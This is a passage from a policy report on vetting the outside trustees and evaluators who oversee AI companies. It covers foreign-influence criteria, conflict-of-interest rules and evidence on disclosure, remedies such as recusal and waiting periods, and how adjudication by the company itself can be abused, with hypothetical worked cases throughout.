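- The foreign property or business is too small or routine to give anyone leverage.

Guideline C, on foreign preference, covers conduct that favours another country over the United States. Examples include taking a job with a foreign government or army, hiding a foreign passport, and acting for a foreign organisation against American interests. Dual citizenship alone does not disqualify anyone. ClearanceJobs' *New dual citizenship guideline security clearance eligibility* (2017) reports that using the rights of a second citizenship could count against a candidate under the 2005 version, and that the change to this guideline was the only major one in 2017.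 Mitigating conditions include having the second citizenship by birth or through a parent, being willing to renounce it if it conflicts with US interests, and having used its rights only before becoming a US citizen.

These guidelines usefully pair each concern with reasons it might not matter, but a company would have to adapt them. A British evaluator owes no loyalty to the United States, so the company would need to replace the loyalty standard with a test such as whether the person would protect its findings if a foreign state wanted them. It should also think hard before copying the rule that officials resolve any doubt in favour of national security, because there is nearly always some doubt about a person with an international career.

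### The "substantive contacts" test

The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) control exports of American weapons technology. Section 126.18 lets a foreign company that receives this technology share it with employees from different countries (eCFR, *Exemptions regarding intra-company, intra-organization, and intra-governmental transfers to employees*). The company can rely on a clearance from its own government. Otherwise, it must have each employee sign a non-disclosure agreement, screen them for "substantive contacts" with restricted countries, and keep the screening records for five years.

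Substantive contacts include:

- regular travel to such a country
- recent or continuing contact with its agents, brokers or nationals
- business relationships with people from there
- a home there
- a salary or other continuing payment from there
- continued allegiance to the country
- any other act that suggests the technology might end up in the wrong hands

Nationality alone does not disqualify an employee. But if an employee has substantive contacts with people from the most restricted countries, which include China, the company must presume a risk unless the State Department decides otherwise.

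The State Department introduced the section in 2011, partly because the old rules had pushed foreign companies to collect employees' nationalities and birthplaces. Akin Gump's *New ITAR Exemption for Dual and Third Country National Employees* (2011) explains that this conflicted with privacy, labour and human-rights laws abroad. Under the new test, companies don't have to ask where someone was born. But read literally, the test covers anyone who regularly phones a parent in China, so the result may be much the same for many immigrants.

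The section has no list of mitigating conditions like the one in SEAD 4. The Directorate of Defense Trade Controls, the State Department office in charge, describes what counts as substantive as "a discretionary standard" in its guidance. A company that is still unsure can write to the office as a last resort. An AI company that used the test voluntarily would have no such office to settle a case about its own trustee. Just Security recommends that AI companies adapt both this test and SEAD 4 for their foreign employees, with SEAD 4 reserved for the most sensitive roles.

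### The research funders' risk matrices

Federal research funders screen scientists before giving them money. Several use a risk matrix, a table that matches types of foreign tie with consequences. The Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, has published one with four factors:

| Factor | Rules out funding | Requires safeguards if it occurred in the past five years |
|---|---|---|
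| Talent programmes | Current participation in a "malign" programme | Participation by the scientist or a co-author |
| Funding | Nothing | Money from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or from an organisation under their jurisdiction |
| Patents | Nothing | US-funded inventions patented first in one of those countries, undisclosed patents filed first elsewhere, or patents shared with someone at a listed organisation |
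| Listed organisations | Joint research on the project with a listed organisation, or funding for one | A post at a listed organisation, or a co-author who has one |

The "listed organisations" are those on any of 13 federal lists, such as the Commerce Department's Entity List. The 2025 matrix used only four lists but went back ten years instead of five, according to *Department of War updates its research security decision matrix* (2026), by the law firm Hogan Lovells. A post counts even if it is unpaid, visiting or honorary, but time as a student does not. Co-authorship can lead to safeguards but does not justify refusing funding on its own. The firm calls the focus on co-authors a real challenge for universities, because papers now have so many authors, some of whom contribute very little.

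A programme is "malign" if it meets two conditions. It must offer the scientist a reward in return for an objectionable commitment, such as handing over unpublished data, recruiting others, hiding the arrangement from an employer, or signing a contract that is nearly impossible to leave. Its sponsor must also be in a country of concern or on an official list. A prestigious title from a Chinese university doesn't by itself make a programme malign, so a screener may need to read the contract.

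The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research in most fields, took a looser approach. Its *Trusted Research Using Safeguards and Transparency (TRUST)* (2024) describes a decision tree with three branches. Staff check for active foreign appointments and research support, and separately for ties that the scientist failed to disclose. A team of five or six people then considers whether the research could have foreseeable national-security uses. If there is a concern, the NSF works with the university on safeguards, with the stated aim of "finding ways to get to 'yes'". The NSF began piloting the process with quantum research, and *Getting to 'Yes'* (Zhang, 2024) reports that the pilot applied to proposals already close to being funded.

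TRUST is hard to copy because the NSF has not specified much of it. GAO found that the framework did not set out risk factors, risk levels, a timetable for safeguards or rights of appeal. NSF officials said they were handling safeguards case by case, with measures such as extra training, travel restrictions or removing someone from a project.

The NSF is also moving towards outright bans. Stony Brook University's *National Science Foundation (NSF) Research Security Guidance* says that from the 2027 fiscal year the agency intends to bar lead researchers on its grants from holding posts at restricted organisations, taking research support from them, or working with them on the funded project. The restricted organisations include hundreds of leading Chinese institutions. A news report excerpted in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New NSF Policy Would Ban Most Collaborations With Chinese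 Scientists* says the plan abandons the earlier attempt to weigh risks against benefits. GovCIO Media's *Federal Research Agencies Tighten Safeguards Against Foreign Interference* reports that the policy must still go through public comment.

A fixed list of countries can miss concerning ties to countries that aren't on it. The OpenAI engineer arrested in October allegedly had contact with a Saudi royal, and Saudi Arabia is not one of the matrix's four countries of concern. Guideline B has no such list, so an official can consider a tie to any country.

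### How a private screener would gather the facts

A private screener would probably start with a questionnaire. It should cover citizenships, foreign posts (including honorary ones), foreign income and property, close relatives abroad and what they do, regular foreign contacts, travel, and any odd requests for information. FEDCAS (2019), a security-clearance consultancy, points out that the government's clearance form asks about foreign ties but not for facts that might make them less worrying. A company can ask for those facts, such as how often the candidate speaks to each relative or whether a post has ended.

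A disclosure form is the only practical way to learn about most family ties, and it gives the screener something to compare with other records. The answers may still be wrong, since a spy will lie and an honest person may forget an old honorary title. The company could therefore also ask for documents, such as the contract for a foreign post. The National Science Foundation's *Important Notice* introduced a documentation requirement for grant recipients in December 2025.

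Publications are the best independent source on academics. A paper usually gives each author's institution and often lists its funders, while patents name inventors and owners. But papers can appear years after the work, so an affiliation printed in 2025 may have ended in 2022. Publication records are also nearly useless for vetting a retired judge or a charity executive, and they leave out private consulting.

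Many false matches come from names. "Wei Zhang" can stand for several names in Chinese characters and is shared by a huge number of people, so a screener should ask for the name in its original script and for an ORCID, a number that identifies an individual researcher. Other false matches come from misreading a genuine document. Navy Times describes two such mistakes in a House committee report prepared with the help of AI. The report named a Chinese state laboratory as the sponsor of a collection of nine essays, but the laboratory had supported only one, which had no American authors or federal funding. The report also treated a paper by an author with Chinese military ties as Pentagon-funded because the paper cited Pentagon-funded work.

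Toby Smith of the Association of American Universities told Navy Times that investigators have mistaken co-authorship for direct contact or shared access to data, and old ties for current ones. Automated tools trained on the same records can repeat these errors.

Company registries can reveal a business the candidate left off the form. Britain's is free to search and gives directors' month and year of birth, which helps distinguish people with the same name. Chinese registries list shareholders and legal representatives, but they are harder to use from abroad and must be searched by the name in Chinese. Delaware does not publish the owners of its private companies. Someone who holds shares through a cousin or an offshore company may not appear in any of these registries.

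Screeners can also check official lists of talent programmes and problem institutions, such as the one the Department of War updates under a 2018 law. These lists don't name the people who joined, so the screener first has to find the programme or institution on a CV, a university website or an award notice. A match is worth following up, but the lack of one is very weak evidence that a person has no such ties, because programmes change their names and some participants have good reason not to disclose their involvement.

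Commercial tools combine many of these sources. Strider, a Utah company, sells software that searches public data in several languages for links between people, organisations and foreign states. Constantin quotes its chief executive as saying that foreign states target big technology companies "in the same way" as countries. This may well be true, but Strider has a commercial interest in the claim. Such tools can find a Chinese-language staff page that an English-speaking analyst would miss, but they can't detect unpublished links, and one wrong match can introduce errors throughout a profile. A company that buys a report should insist on seeing the document behind each alleged link. If the report concerns a named candidate, the company should also check whether California's disclosure rules apply.

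Experienced screeners disagree somewhat about how far to trust automation. Jeffrey Stoff, a former intelligence analyst quoted by Navy Times, would give software the tedious work of comparing disclosure forms with blacklists, and wants more people who know the languages and the rules. David Cattler, who until September 2025 led the agency that vets people for security clearances, thinks automation helps staff find the important cases among many duplicate alerts. Both want a human to review the results.

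The Pentagon has had very few such people. Its inspector general studied the problem in *Evaluation of DoD Policies and Procedures to Protect National Security Academic Research* (2025), which contains classified material and is public only in redacted form. According to Navy Times, two people were overseeing more than 27,000 research awards. About 80% of the Air Force transactions that the inspector general sampled lacked documents that could reveal problematic ties. The Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, admitted that they had not done the required annual checks for banned talent programmes. In January 2026 the Department of War ordered work on automated vetting and continuous monitoring.

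An AI company with only a few dozen outside overseers can have someone read every file, call the candidate about anything strange and check any translations. It therefore has little excuse for rejecting a candidate because of a software score.

### A worked case

In a hypothetical case set in December 2026, an AI company wants Professor Zhao, a biologist, as an unpaid adviser on its biological-weapons tests. She was born in Hangzhou, moved to the United States in 2003 and became a citizen in 2014. She has an American husband and two children. She spent the 2018–19 academic year as a paid visiting professor at a Chinese state university that is now on the Entity List. She has received no Chinese money since then, and her last paper with anyone there came out in 2020. Her parents, retired schoolteachers, still live in Hangzhou. She phones them every Sunday and visits most summers. She disclosed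 all of this on the company's form.

| Criteria | Visiting post, 2018–19 | Parents in China | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEAD 4, Guidelines B and C | Minor, because it is old and disclosed | A serious concern, but open to mitigation | Could go either way |
| ITAR section 126.18 | Minor, because pay and collaboration have ended | Regular travel and continuing contact | Presumed risk |
| Pentagon matrix | Outside the five-year period | Not a factor | No safeguards needed |
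| NSF's TRUST, first two branches | Neither active nor hidden | Not a factor | No concern |

Under SEAD 4, the decision depends mainly on her parents. It counts against her that her weekly calls with them are not "casual and infrequent" and that China has a record of seeking American secrets. In her favour, her parents have never held sensitive jobs, and she has spent more than 20 years building a life and family in the United States. A reasonable official could decide either way, though the rule about doubt might lead them to decide against her. Under Guideline C, an official might ask whether a state university counts as a foreign government employer, but a disclosed teaching post that ended seven years ago is weak evidence that she prefers China.

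The ITAR test gives the harshest result. Her trips and phone calls look like substantive contacts, and because the country is China, the company would have to presume a risk. It could not simply discount that risk by citing her American family or her parents' harmless careers.

She passes the Pentagon's matrix and the first two branches of TRUST. Under the third branch, reviewers might worry about biological-weapons research, but because of the subject rather than her parents. Her lack of current Chinese funding helps under every set of criteria, though it doesn't remove the family tie.

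Small differences in the facts would change the results. If she had held the visiting post in 2022–23, the Pentagon's matrix would require safeguards because the university is on a list and because it paid her. The payment would count even if the university were not listed. By the summer of 2028, the post would fall outside the five-year period and the requirement would lapse. If her parents moved to Toronto, most of the concern under SEAD 4 and ITAR would disappear, but the matrix result would stay the same.

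If she had instead deliberately left the visiting post off the form, the omission would be a reason to doubt her honesty under SEAD 4, although correcting it promptly, before anyone confronted her, would help. TRUST has a branch for non-disclosure, and a pattern of omissions also raises concerns under the Pentagon's matrix. The company should still ask her about the gap before assuming it was deliberate.

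The criteria differ because officials wrote them to protect different things. The Pentagon's matrix covers research that scientists ordinarily publish, so the funder mainly needs to know who else is paying for the work or has a claim on it. A foreign government would have little reason to threaten a scientist's parents for results that will be in a journal next year, but much more reason to do so for unpublished findings about biological weapons. An AI company that relied on the matrix alone would therefore miss the most worrying thing about Zhao's situation.

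Guideline B is therefore the best starting point for the company, with the matrix as a checklist for jobs and money. The company should ask Zhao whether anyone has approached her or her parents, whether she would report an approach, and whether she would leave all work devices at home when she visits. If her answers are good, the facts seem to support giving her at least some access. However, the company cannot learn from her or from any public database whether Chinese intelligence has already taken an interest in her parents. US counterintelligence might know, and Guideline B allows officials to use such information even when it is classified.

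## Finding and handling ties to developers, rivals and investors

Someone reviewing Professor Zhao's conflicts of interest would ask who funds her laboratory, what her pension holds and whether she hopes to work for the company one day. They would pay little attention to her parents, who would worry a counterintelligence officer. Financial and career ties are easier to establish than foreign influence, because most people will declare a shareholding if asked. Deciding which ties matter is harder, because almost everyone who knows enough about advanced AI to oversee it has a few.

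### The ties to look for

Owning shares in the overseen company is the clearest conflict of interest. A trustee with $1 million of Anthropic stock would probably lose money by holding back a profitable model. Options, which give someone the right to buy shares later at a fixed price, can distort judgement even more. Their holder gains if the price rises sharply and loses little if it collapses, so a risky early release looks better than it should.

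Owning part of a company through a fund usually creates a much weaker tie than owning its shares directly. Suppose an evaluator has $300,000 in an index fund, the fund keeps 5% of its money in a cloud company, and a stake in the AI developer makes up 6% of the cloud company's value. The evaluator's share of the developer is worth 300,000 × 0.05 × 0.06, or $900. Even if the developer doubled in value, the evaluator would gain only $900. But some indirect holdings are large. A partner in a venture fund that has put half its money into one AI company stands to gain or lose a lot without personally owning any of the company's shares.

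Consultants want to be hired again, and a director of another company owes that company a legal duty of loyalty. US antitrust law generally forbids one person from sitting on the boards of two sizeable competitors, so a few of these conflicts are illegal.

Grants and donations are harder to judge, because donors to AI safety work often own stakes in AI companies. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* reports that the non-profit, which tests AI models, got 32% of its 2025 revenue from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees. The donations were unrestricted and Transluce took no money from the companies themselves, but it still has reason to care what those donors think. The policy counts only donors who worked for a developer when they gave, so the 32% would exclude a gift from someone who had left Anthropic a week earlier.

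Transluce's ties are not unusual. Bak-Coleman's critical blog post *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) concludes that many of the AI Evaluator Forum's twelve members grew with funding from the effective altruism movement, and that people move freely between them and the industry. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, reports that the United Nations' scientific panel on AI also has close ties to people who financed OpenAI and Anthropic.

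Family ties matter most when a household shares its money, because a husband's stock options are in practice his wife's too. Shivon Zilis, who has children with Elon Musk, sat on OpenAI's board until March 2023, the month Musk incorporated the rival company xAI. Friendships are harder to write rules for. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest.

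The last kind of tie is an interest in future dealings with the company. An overseer who hopes for a job there has a reason to please it, and a register of shareholdings won't show this. An evaluator may also fear losing access to the next model.

Ties to a rival usually push an overseer towards a harsh review and a delayed launch, and they add a motive to leak. Organisations can have these ties as well as individuals. Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, invested in April 2025 in Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, and Goodfire became an embedded assessor for OpenAI in November 2026. Bak-Coleman (2026) raises this case in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* and notes that the public announcements do not reveal whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

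### Whether ties change votes

The best evidence comes from the advisory committees of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Their members are outside experts who declare their financial interests, hear the evidence on a drug, and vote in public on what the agency should do.

*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at Food and Drug Administration Drug Advisory Committee Meetings* (Lurie and colleagues, 2006) examined the records of 221 meetings from 2001 to 2004. At least one voter disclosed a conflict at 73% of the meetings. In total, 28% of voters disclosed one, but only 1% of committee members recused themselves. At the 76 meetings that voted on particular drugs, some kinds of conflict were weakly linked to how people voted. Excluding the conflicted voters would have made the margin less favourable to the drug at most of these meetings, but would not have changed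 the majority decision at any of them.

*Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) examined votes by nearly 1,400 committee members between 1997 and 2011. The odds of voting in favor of a drug's maker were 1.49 times as high for members with ties only to that maker as for members with no ties, and 4.97 times as high for members who sat on an advisory board for the maker but for none of its competitors. If a member without ties had an even chance of voting for the maker, the chances for the other two groups would be about 60% and 83%. Members with ties to both the maker and its competitors showed no such bias.

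These correlations don't prove that the ties changed votes, because a doctor who already thinks well of a company's drugs is more likely to agree to advise it and would have voted for its drugs anyway. The FDA had also kept some of the most conflicted people off the committees, so the studies can't show how those people would have voted. Still, an advisory-board seat seems to deserve more suspicion than its modest fee suggests, and the same may be true of seats on AI companies' advisory councils.

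An evaluator who works for several AI developers depends less on any one of them and may be fairer as a result. But the evaluator also knows several companies' secrets, which can increase the risk of a leak. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) mentions the worry that information will spill from one client to another.

Lurie's finding that no majority changed sides is also less reassuring for a small body. A drug committee may have a dozen or more voters, but Anthropic's Trust currently has four members, so one trustee's vote can turn a majority into a tie.

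Advisers can receive rewards after they vote. *Hidden conflicts?* (2018), Charles Piller's investigation for the journal *Science*, traced later payments to 107 doctors who had advised the FDA on 28 drugs it went on to approve. Forty of them later received more than $10,000 in earnings or research support from the makers of those drugs or from competitors, and seven received more than $1 million. Nobody has shown that the doctors expected the money when they voted, but a conflict form filled in on the day of the meeting would not have recorded the payments whether they expected them or not.

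### The rules now in use

When Anthropic introduced the Trust, it said that trustees must be "financially disinterested" and that the Trust's design should insulate them from any financial interest in the company. That account doesn't define "financially disinterested". Read narrowly, the phrase covers Anthropic shares but not a stake in OpenAI, a spouse's options or the hope of a job. Anthropic's stock-market listing adds a small problem, because ordinary index funds may end up holding its shares. Unless the rule exempts diversified funds, a trustee could breach it through a pension invested in one.

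The main standard for evaluators is AEF-1, which the AI Evaluator Forum issued on 4 December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. Transluce founded and chairs the forum. AEF-1 requires an evaluator to publish and follow a conflict-of-interest policy. The company under evaluation must not control the evaluator's finances or organisation. The evaluator must also clearly disclose potential conflicts, including any equity stake that a competitor of the company holds in it. A checklist covers whether staff on the evaluation "simultaneously work for" the company or its direct competitors.

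Bak-Coleman objects to the word "simultaneously" in the checklist's question about employment, which leaves out anyone who left the company last month or has just finished a consulting job there. When METR assessed Anthropic this autumn, one of its evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and the checklist answer on simultaneous employment was still "No". Tom Cunningham went from OpenAI to METR and then contributed to a METR report that evaluated OpenAI, but the report's checklist did not mention his recent job. The checklist also has no specific question that would reveal shares owned by an evaluator's sister.

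Some of this criticism applies more to the disclosure form than to the standard. The general duty to disclose potential conflicts could cover job talks, and Bak-Coleman's source for them is METR's own list of disclosures. But people filling in a form answer the specific questions on it, and better questions already exist. The scientific journal *PNAS* asks authors about interests from the previous 48 months. Under US federal law, an official who is negotiating for a job with a company generally may not work on matters that affect its finances, much as if the official had invested in it.

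In September 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum asked for more in *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about evaluators who work inside AI companies. The letter opposes letting AI companies own or govern the evaluators' organisations, do other significant business with them, or make any reward depend on the findings. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) followed a month later with similar criteria, including that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. The same post names the consulting firm Accenture as one of Anthropic's evaluators. The two companies also have what looks like other significant business, a partnership announced in December 2025 under which Accenture would train about 30,000 of its people to use Claude and help sell it to large businesses.

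Brundage and colleagues make the most detailed proposal for individuals. They recommend that the lead auditor hold no direct equity in the company under audit and disclose any indirect conflicts. Other team members may own shares in the company if they disclose them. The proposal doesn't bar everyone with shares because many experts on frontier AI hold equity in frontier AI companies, and excluding them all "could leave the pool of qualified auditors too small". Former employees of private companies also can't always sell their shares at short notice. For people who have only just left a company, Brundage and colleagues suggest a narrow technical role under somebody else's lead.

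The compromise is reasonable as long as the lead actually directs the audit. If a specialist with $2 million in the company's stock runs the one test on which the conclusion depends, it does not help much that the person who signs the report owns none. Brundage and colleagues mention that a lead could act as a front for a subcontractor, and suggest that leads sign their findings. Several of the paper's co-authors work for METR, Transluce or Apollo Research, which would be obvious candidates to carry out the audits, so they know the labour market well but also have an interest in rules their employers can meet.

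The paper has separate rules for audit firms. Other professions start to worry when one client supplies 10% or 15% of a firm's fees, but there are so few frontier AI companies that an AI audit firm might struggle to stay under either figure. The paper proposes stricter conditions for deeper audits. The second of its four levels of assurance would add waiting periods and a broader client base, and the third would require the money to come from someone other than the audited company.

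Ties to rivals get less attention. The recommendation on lead auditors covers shares only in the company under audit. Transluce bars staff from evaluating a developer in which they, a spouse or a dependant have a significant financial interest, though its policy doesn't define "significant". This minimum rule does not stop someone with OpenAI shares from evaluating Anthropic. Two US cardiology associations do cover ties to rivals when they write treatment guidelines, according to Bak-Coleman. A panellist with a tie to a company whose product competes with the one under discussion may join the discussion but not vote.

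### What disclosure can and can't do

Disclosure is the mildest remedy and the most popular, partly because it requires so little. A company or trust that learns of a tie can remove the person from the case, but readers of a published report can only discount the findings slightly, by an amount they have to guess.

In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) had 147 students play a game with jars of coins. Estimators saw each jar briefly from a distance and guessed its value, earning more for closer guesses. Advisers could study the jar closely and sent the estimator a recommendation. In one of the three groups, advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate. In the other two, they earned more when the estimator guessed high, and in one of those the estimator knew this.

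Advisers with no conflict recommended guesses of about $16.50 on average. Those with an undisclosed conflict recommended about $20, and those with a disclosed conflict about $24. Estimators discounted the advice more when they knew about the conflict, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration, so their final guesses rose from about $17 to about $18. Disclosure increased the advisers' earnings and reduced those of the estimators it was meant to protect.

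In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), the same researchers proposed two reasons why advisers who disclose a conflict of interest may exaggerate. They may feel entitled to because they have given fair warning, or they may do it deliberately to make up for how much they expect people to discount their advice.

Not every experiment has found the same result. Ismayilov and Potters (2013) found that disclosing an adviser's interests neither hurt nor helped. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) found that advisers who could avoid a conflict of interest were more likely to do so when they would otherwise have had to disclose it. Students advising strangers about coins also have no reputation to protect, while a trustee or a METR researcher has a good deal to lose from a slanted report.

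An AI company should make its overseers disclose their ties early, because some will drop a tie to avoid declaring it. It should not assume that disclosing the remaining ties in a line at the end of a report resolves them. The disclosure should at least include amounts. The UN's AI panel has named its funders, the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, but not what each paid, according to Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*. Readers therefore can't tell how much the panel depends on any one funder. It also helps to settle the rules before anyone has a conflict to defend. The resolution that set up the panel did not specify how it would adopt its rules of procedure, as Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* explains, whereas the UN's climate and biodiversity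 panels left such rules, including those on conflicts, to a meeting of all member states.

### Stronger remedies and the people who left

Recusal works well when an overseer's tie affects only a separable part of the work, such as a single supplier's contract, but badly when it affects the whole job.

Jason Matheny was one of Anthropic's first five trustees while also running RAND, which advises governments on AI and wrote the scale reviewers have used to judge Anthropic's security. Anthropic later said that he had stepped down in December 2023 to pre-empt conflicts that might arise with RAND's policy work. He could have recused himself from Trust business involving regulation or security, but that would have excluded him from much of what the Trust is for. There is no public sign that he had done anything wrong or that anyone pushed him out.

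Divestment, or selling the asset, removes the financial motive but not old loyalties, and it only works for things a person can sell. It could not have resolved Reid Hoffman's conflicts when he left OpenAI's board in March 2023. He was a partner at Greylock, a venture capital firm that was investing in AI companies, some of them likely to be OpenAI's customers, and he gave this as his reason for leaving. He had also co-founded Inflection AI, which was about to release its own chatbot, and sat on the board of Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Recusal would have failed too, because an OpenAI director who has to leave every discussion of chatbots, customers or Microsoft would miss much of the board's work.

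Hoffman's departure looks like the right result, but it had a downside. Semafor reported in November 2023 that he was privately unhappy about leaving. He was one of three directors who left that year, and the board had shrunk from nine members to six by the time it fired Sam Altman. A conflict rule can change who governs a company, which gives insiders a reason to enforce it selectively.

A waiver lets a person serve despite a known conflict. The FDA can grant one to a committee member when its need for that person's expertise outweighs the risk. How strict a waiver is depends on its conditions. It should always be in writing, with the reason and an end date, because an informal waiver looks the same as a missed conflict. Adam D'Angelo, another OpenAI director, ran Quora, whose Poe service sells access to chatbots from OpenAI and its competitors. He stayed on the board, and OpenAI does not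 seem to have explained publicly how it handled the overlap, as a published waiver would have done.

Some ties can only be handled by exclusion. Paul Christiano, another of the first trustees, left the Trust in April 2024 to become head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. That August the institute agreed with Anthropic to test the company's models before release. Nobody could sensibly help govern a company and test it for the government at the same time, so he had to give up one of the roles. After he left, the Trust operated with three of its five members for more than a year. His past role also raised a conflict in his government job, because ethics rules generally expect officials to stay out of matters involving an organisation they served in the past year unless their agency approves.

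A waiting period addresses the conflict of interest that arises when an overseer may later take a job at the company. The clearest case for one is Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar's move from the Trust to an executive post at Anthropic in August 2026. Trustees help choose the directors who supervise Anthropic's executives. A trustee who wants to become an executive has a reason not to upset them, and senior executives normally receive company stock, which trustees may not hold. There is no public account of when the talks with Cuéllar began or whether he stepped back from Trust business during them. Nothing suggests that he went easy on the company, but the public cannot check.

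Since 2002, US law has barred an accounting firm from auditing a listed company if the company's chief executive or finance chief worked on the company's audit for that firm within the previous year. Anthropic could similarly promise not to hire trustees until a year after they leave, the length of a trustee's term. Under that rule, it would have had to wait to hire Cuéllar or find someone else.

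Stopping a former trustee from joining a rival would be harder than restricting the company's own hiring. California law voids most contracts that restrain people from taking a job, so a company there may have to rely on the duty of confidentiality. A lawyer should check both kinds of restriction. Whatever the rule on hiring, overseers should have to report an approach about a job on the day it happens and recuse themselves until either side rules out the job.

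### A worked declaration

In a hypothetical case, an AI company asks Professor Dobson, a computer-security specialist, to lead a three-person outside review of how well its next model can hack. The fee is a flat $60,000. The review begins in January 2027 and has to finish in March, before the launch. She declares the following:

1. $300,000 in the index fund from the earlier example.
2. Shares worth about $400,000 in a rival developer, where she worked until March 2025. The rival is private, and she can sell only when it next arranges a sale for shareholders, in April.
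3. $12,000 from the overseen company in 2024 for two days of advice on phishing.
4. A grant of $200,000 a year, a third of her laboratory's budget, from a foundation whose main donor was an early investor in the company. It comes up for renewal in 2029.
5. A brother who sells the company's products to hospitals and owns about $250,000 of its shares.
6. A conversation in November in which the company's head of security asked whether she would consider a full-time job. She replied that she would think about it after the review.

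The company can ignore the index fund, which gives her about $900 of exposure. The phishing work was small and finished long ago, but it falls within the 48 months that *PNAS* uses, so the published review should mention it and state the amount.

The grant is large enough to matter to her, but the foundation won't decide on renewal for another two years, and the donor is one step removed from that decision. Publishing the size of the grant and the donor's investment is probably enough. If the renewal were due in February, somebody else should lead.

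The reviewer's brother falls outside a rule that covers only spouses and dependants. He would gain from a successful launch, but his work is far from what she is testing and their finances are separate. She should disclose the tie and agree not to discuss the review with him. If he had built the safeguards she was testing, she would have to recuse herself from that part of the review.

The reviewer should decline the job offer in writing before she starts. Otherwise, she would be judging the company while it decides whether to hire her. The company should also agree not to approach her again until a year after the review.

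The remaining problem, her shares in the rival, is the most serious. They would not disqualify her under the proposed rule for lead auditors or under Transluce's minimum rule, because neither covers shares in a competitor. Yet if a damning review lifted the rival's value by 5%, she would gain $20,000, a third of her fee. She would also be reading findings that would be valuable to the rival, and disclosing her shares would not reduce that risk. Recusing herself from part of the review would not help either, because all of it concerns the company's model. She also can't sell the shares until after the review ends.

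The company should therefore find another lead for this review. Professor Dobson can help design the tests in January, as long as she does not see the results. If she sells the shares in April, she can lead the next review.

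## Who decides, and how a refusal can be challenged

Someone still has to decide what to do about Professor Zhao's form and Professor Dobson's declaration. Vetting professionals call this step adjudication. The decision-maker reviews the file of findings and grants, limits or refuses access. In both examples the company made the decision, even though Zhao and Dobson would be checking that same company.

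Adjudication is a separate job from investigation. Once an investigator has established that Zhao phones her parents every Sunday, an adjudicator decides whether those calls should keep her away from biological-weapons tests. The decision may depend on who the adjudicator is.

Most employers have a reason not to vet too strictly, since a bank that does so loses some good cashiers. An AI company may lack that reason when it vets overseers, because being too strict might only spare it some awkward questions. The blog post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argues that the Trust exists to act against the interests of "massively incentivized stakeholders", and that a badly drafted agreement could leave it without practical power even if nobody meant to sabotage it. A company veto over trustees, labelled as a security measure, could have the same effect.

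A company might also refuse only in part, by accepting a new trustee but withholding its security reviews from them. Outsiders would find this harder to notice than an empty seat, because the company's website would still list the trustee.

### Security as a pretext

Anyone who has worked abroad, invested money and known a lot of people will have some minor concern in their file. A decision-maker who wants to keep out a critic can therefore reject them by treating that concern as serious.

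The best-known example is J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that built the first atomic bomb. In 1954 he was an outside consultant to the US Atomic Energy Commission, which revoked his clearance a day before his contract ran out. The charges against him included his opposition to a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Lewis Strauss, the commission's chairman and a personal enemy, helped choose the hearing panel and then voted on the final decision. In 2022 the energy secretary cancelled the decision because the commission had broken its own rules. But Oppenheimer had also lied to security officers during the war about an approach on behalf of the Soviet Union, so there was a real concern as well as a bad motive. People outside the process usually can't tell which of the two led to a refusal, so the procedure has to be fair whatever the motive.

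A dispute at OpenAI has some of the same features, although it concerns an employee. OpenAI fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner says the supposed leak was a planning document he sent to three outside researchers for comment. He also says the company had earlier reprimanded him for giving board members a memo criticising its security. OpenAI says his security concerns did not lead to his dismissal.

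When a candidate is friendly to the company, a real concern may get too little weight. Suppose a retired official has praised the company in public and also has a consulting contract with a Gulf state's investment fund. A chief executive who wants him on an advisory council can call the contract routine and ask the security office to hurry. Because the office works for the chief executive, it may soon drop any objection. Something similar can happen in government. Tricia Newbold, who worked in the White House's personnel security office, told a House committee in 2019 that senior officials had overturned 25 denials.

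The best test for either problem is to compare similar cases. If a company refused a critic because of a visiting post in Singapore, did it accept an admirer who had held a similar post? The comparison is possible only if the company records its decisions and the reasons for them.

### Anthropic's trustees and directors

Trustees choose new trustees in consultation with Anthropic. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance article, by lawyers who helped design the Trust, the trustees must ask for and consider the views of the company's directors and chief executive, but they make the choice themselves. Trustees serve one-year terms so that their peers re-evaluate them often. If Anthropic's security office objected to a candidate, the trustees would have to listen, but on this account they could appoint the person anyway.

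The company has more control over what trustees see. Trustees can request any information reasonably appropriate to the Trust's purpose, but the company can withhold some of it for certain purposes. The lawyers' two examples are protecting customers' confidential information and avoiding clearly unreasonable expense. Neither example covers doubts about whether a trustee can keep a secret, though the lawyers don't present the list as complete.

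That article dates from 2023, and the trust agreement stayed secret until Anthropic's stock-market filing of 26 October 2026. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists it as Exhibit 99.1. That exhibit is the first place to check whether a security objection can block or remove a trustee, and it takes precedence over the lawyers' summary wherever the two differ. The cover of Anthropic's prospectus describes the trustees as experts in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, but doesn't mention vetting.

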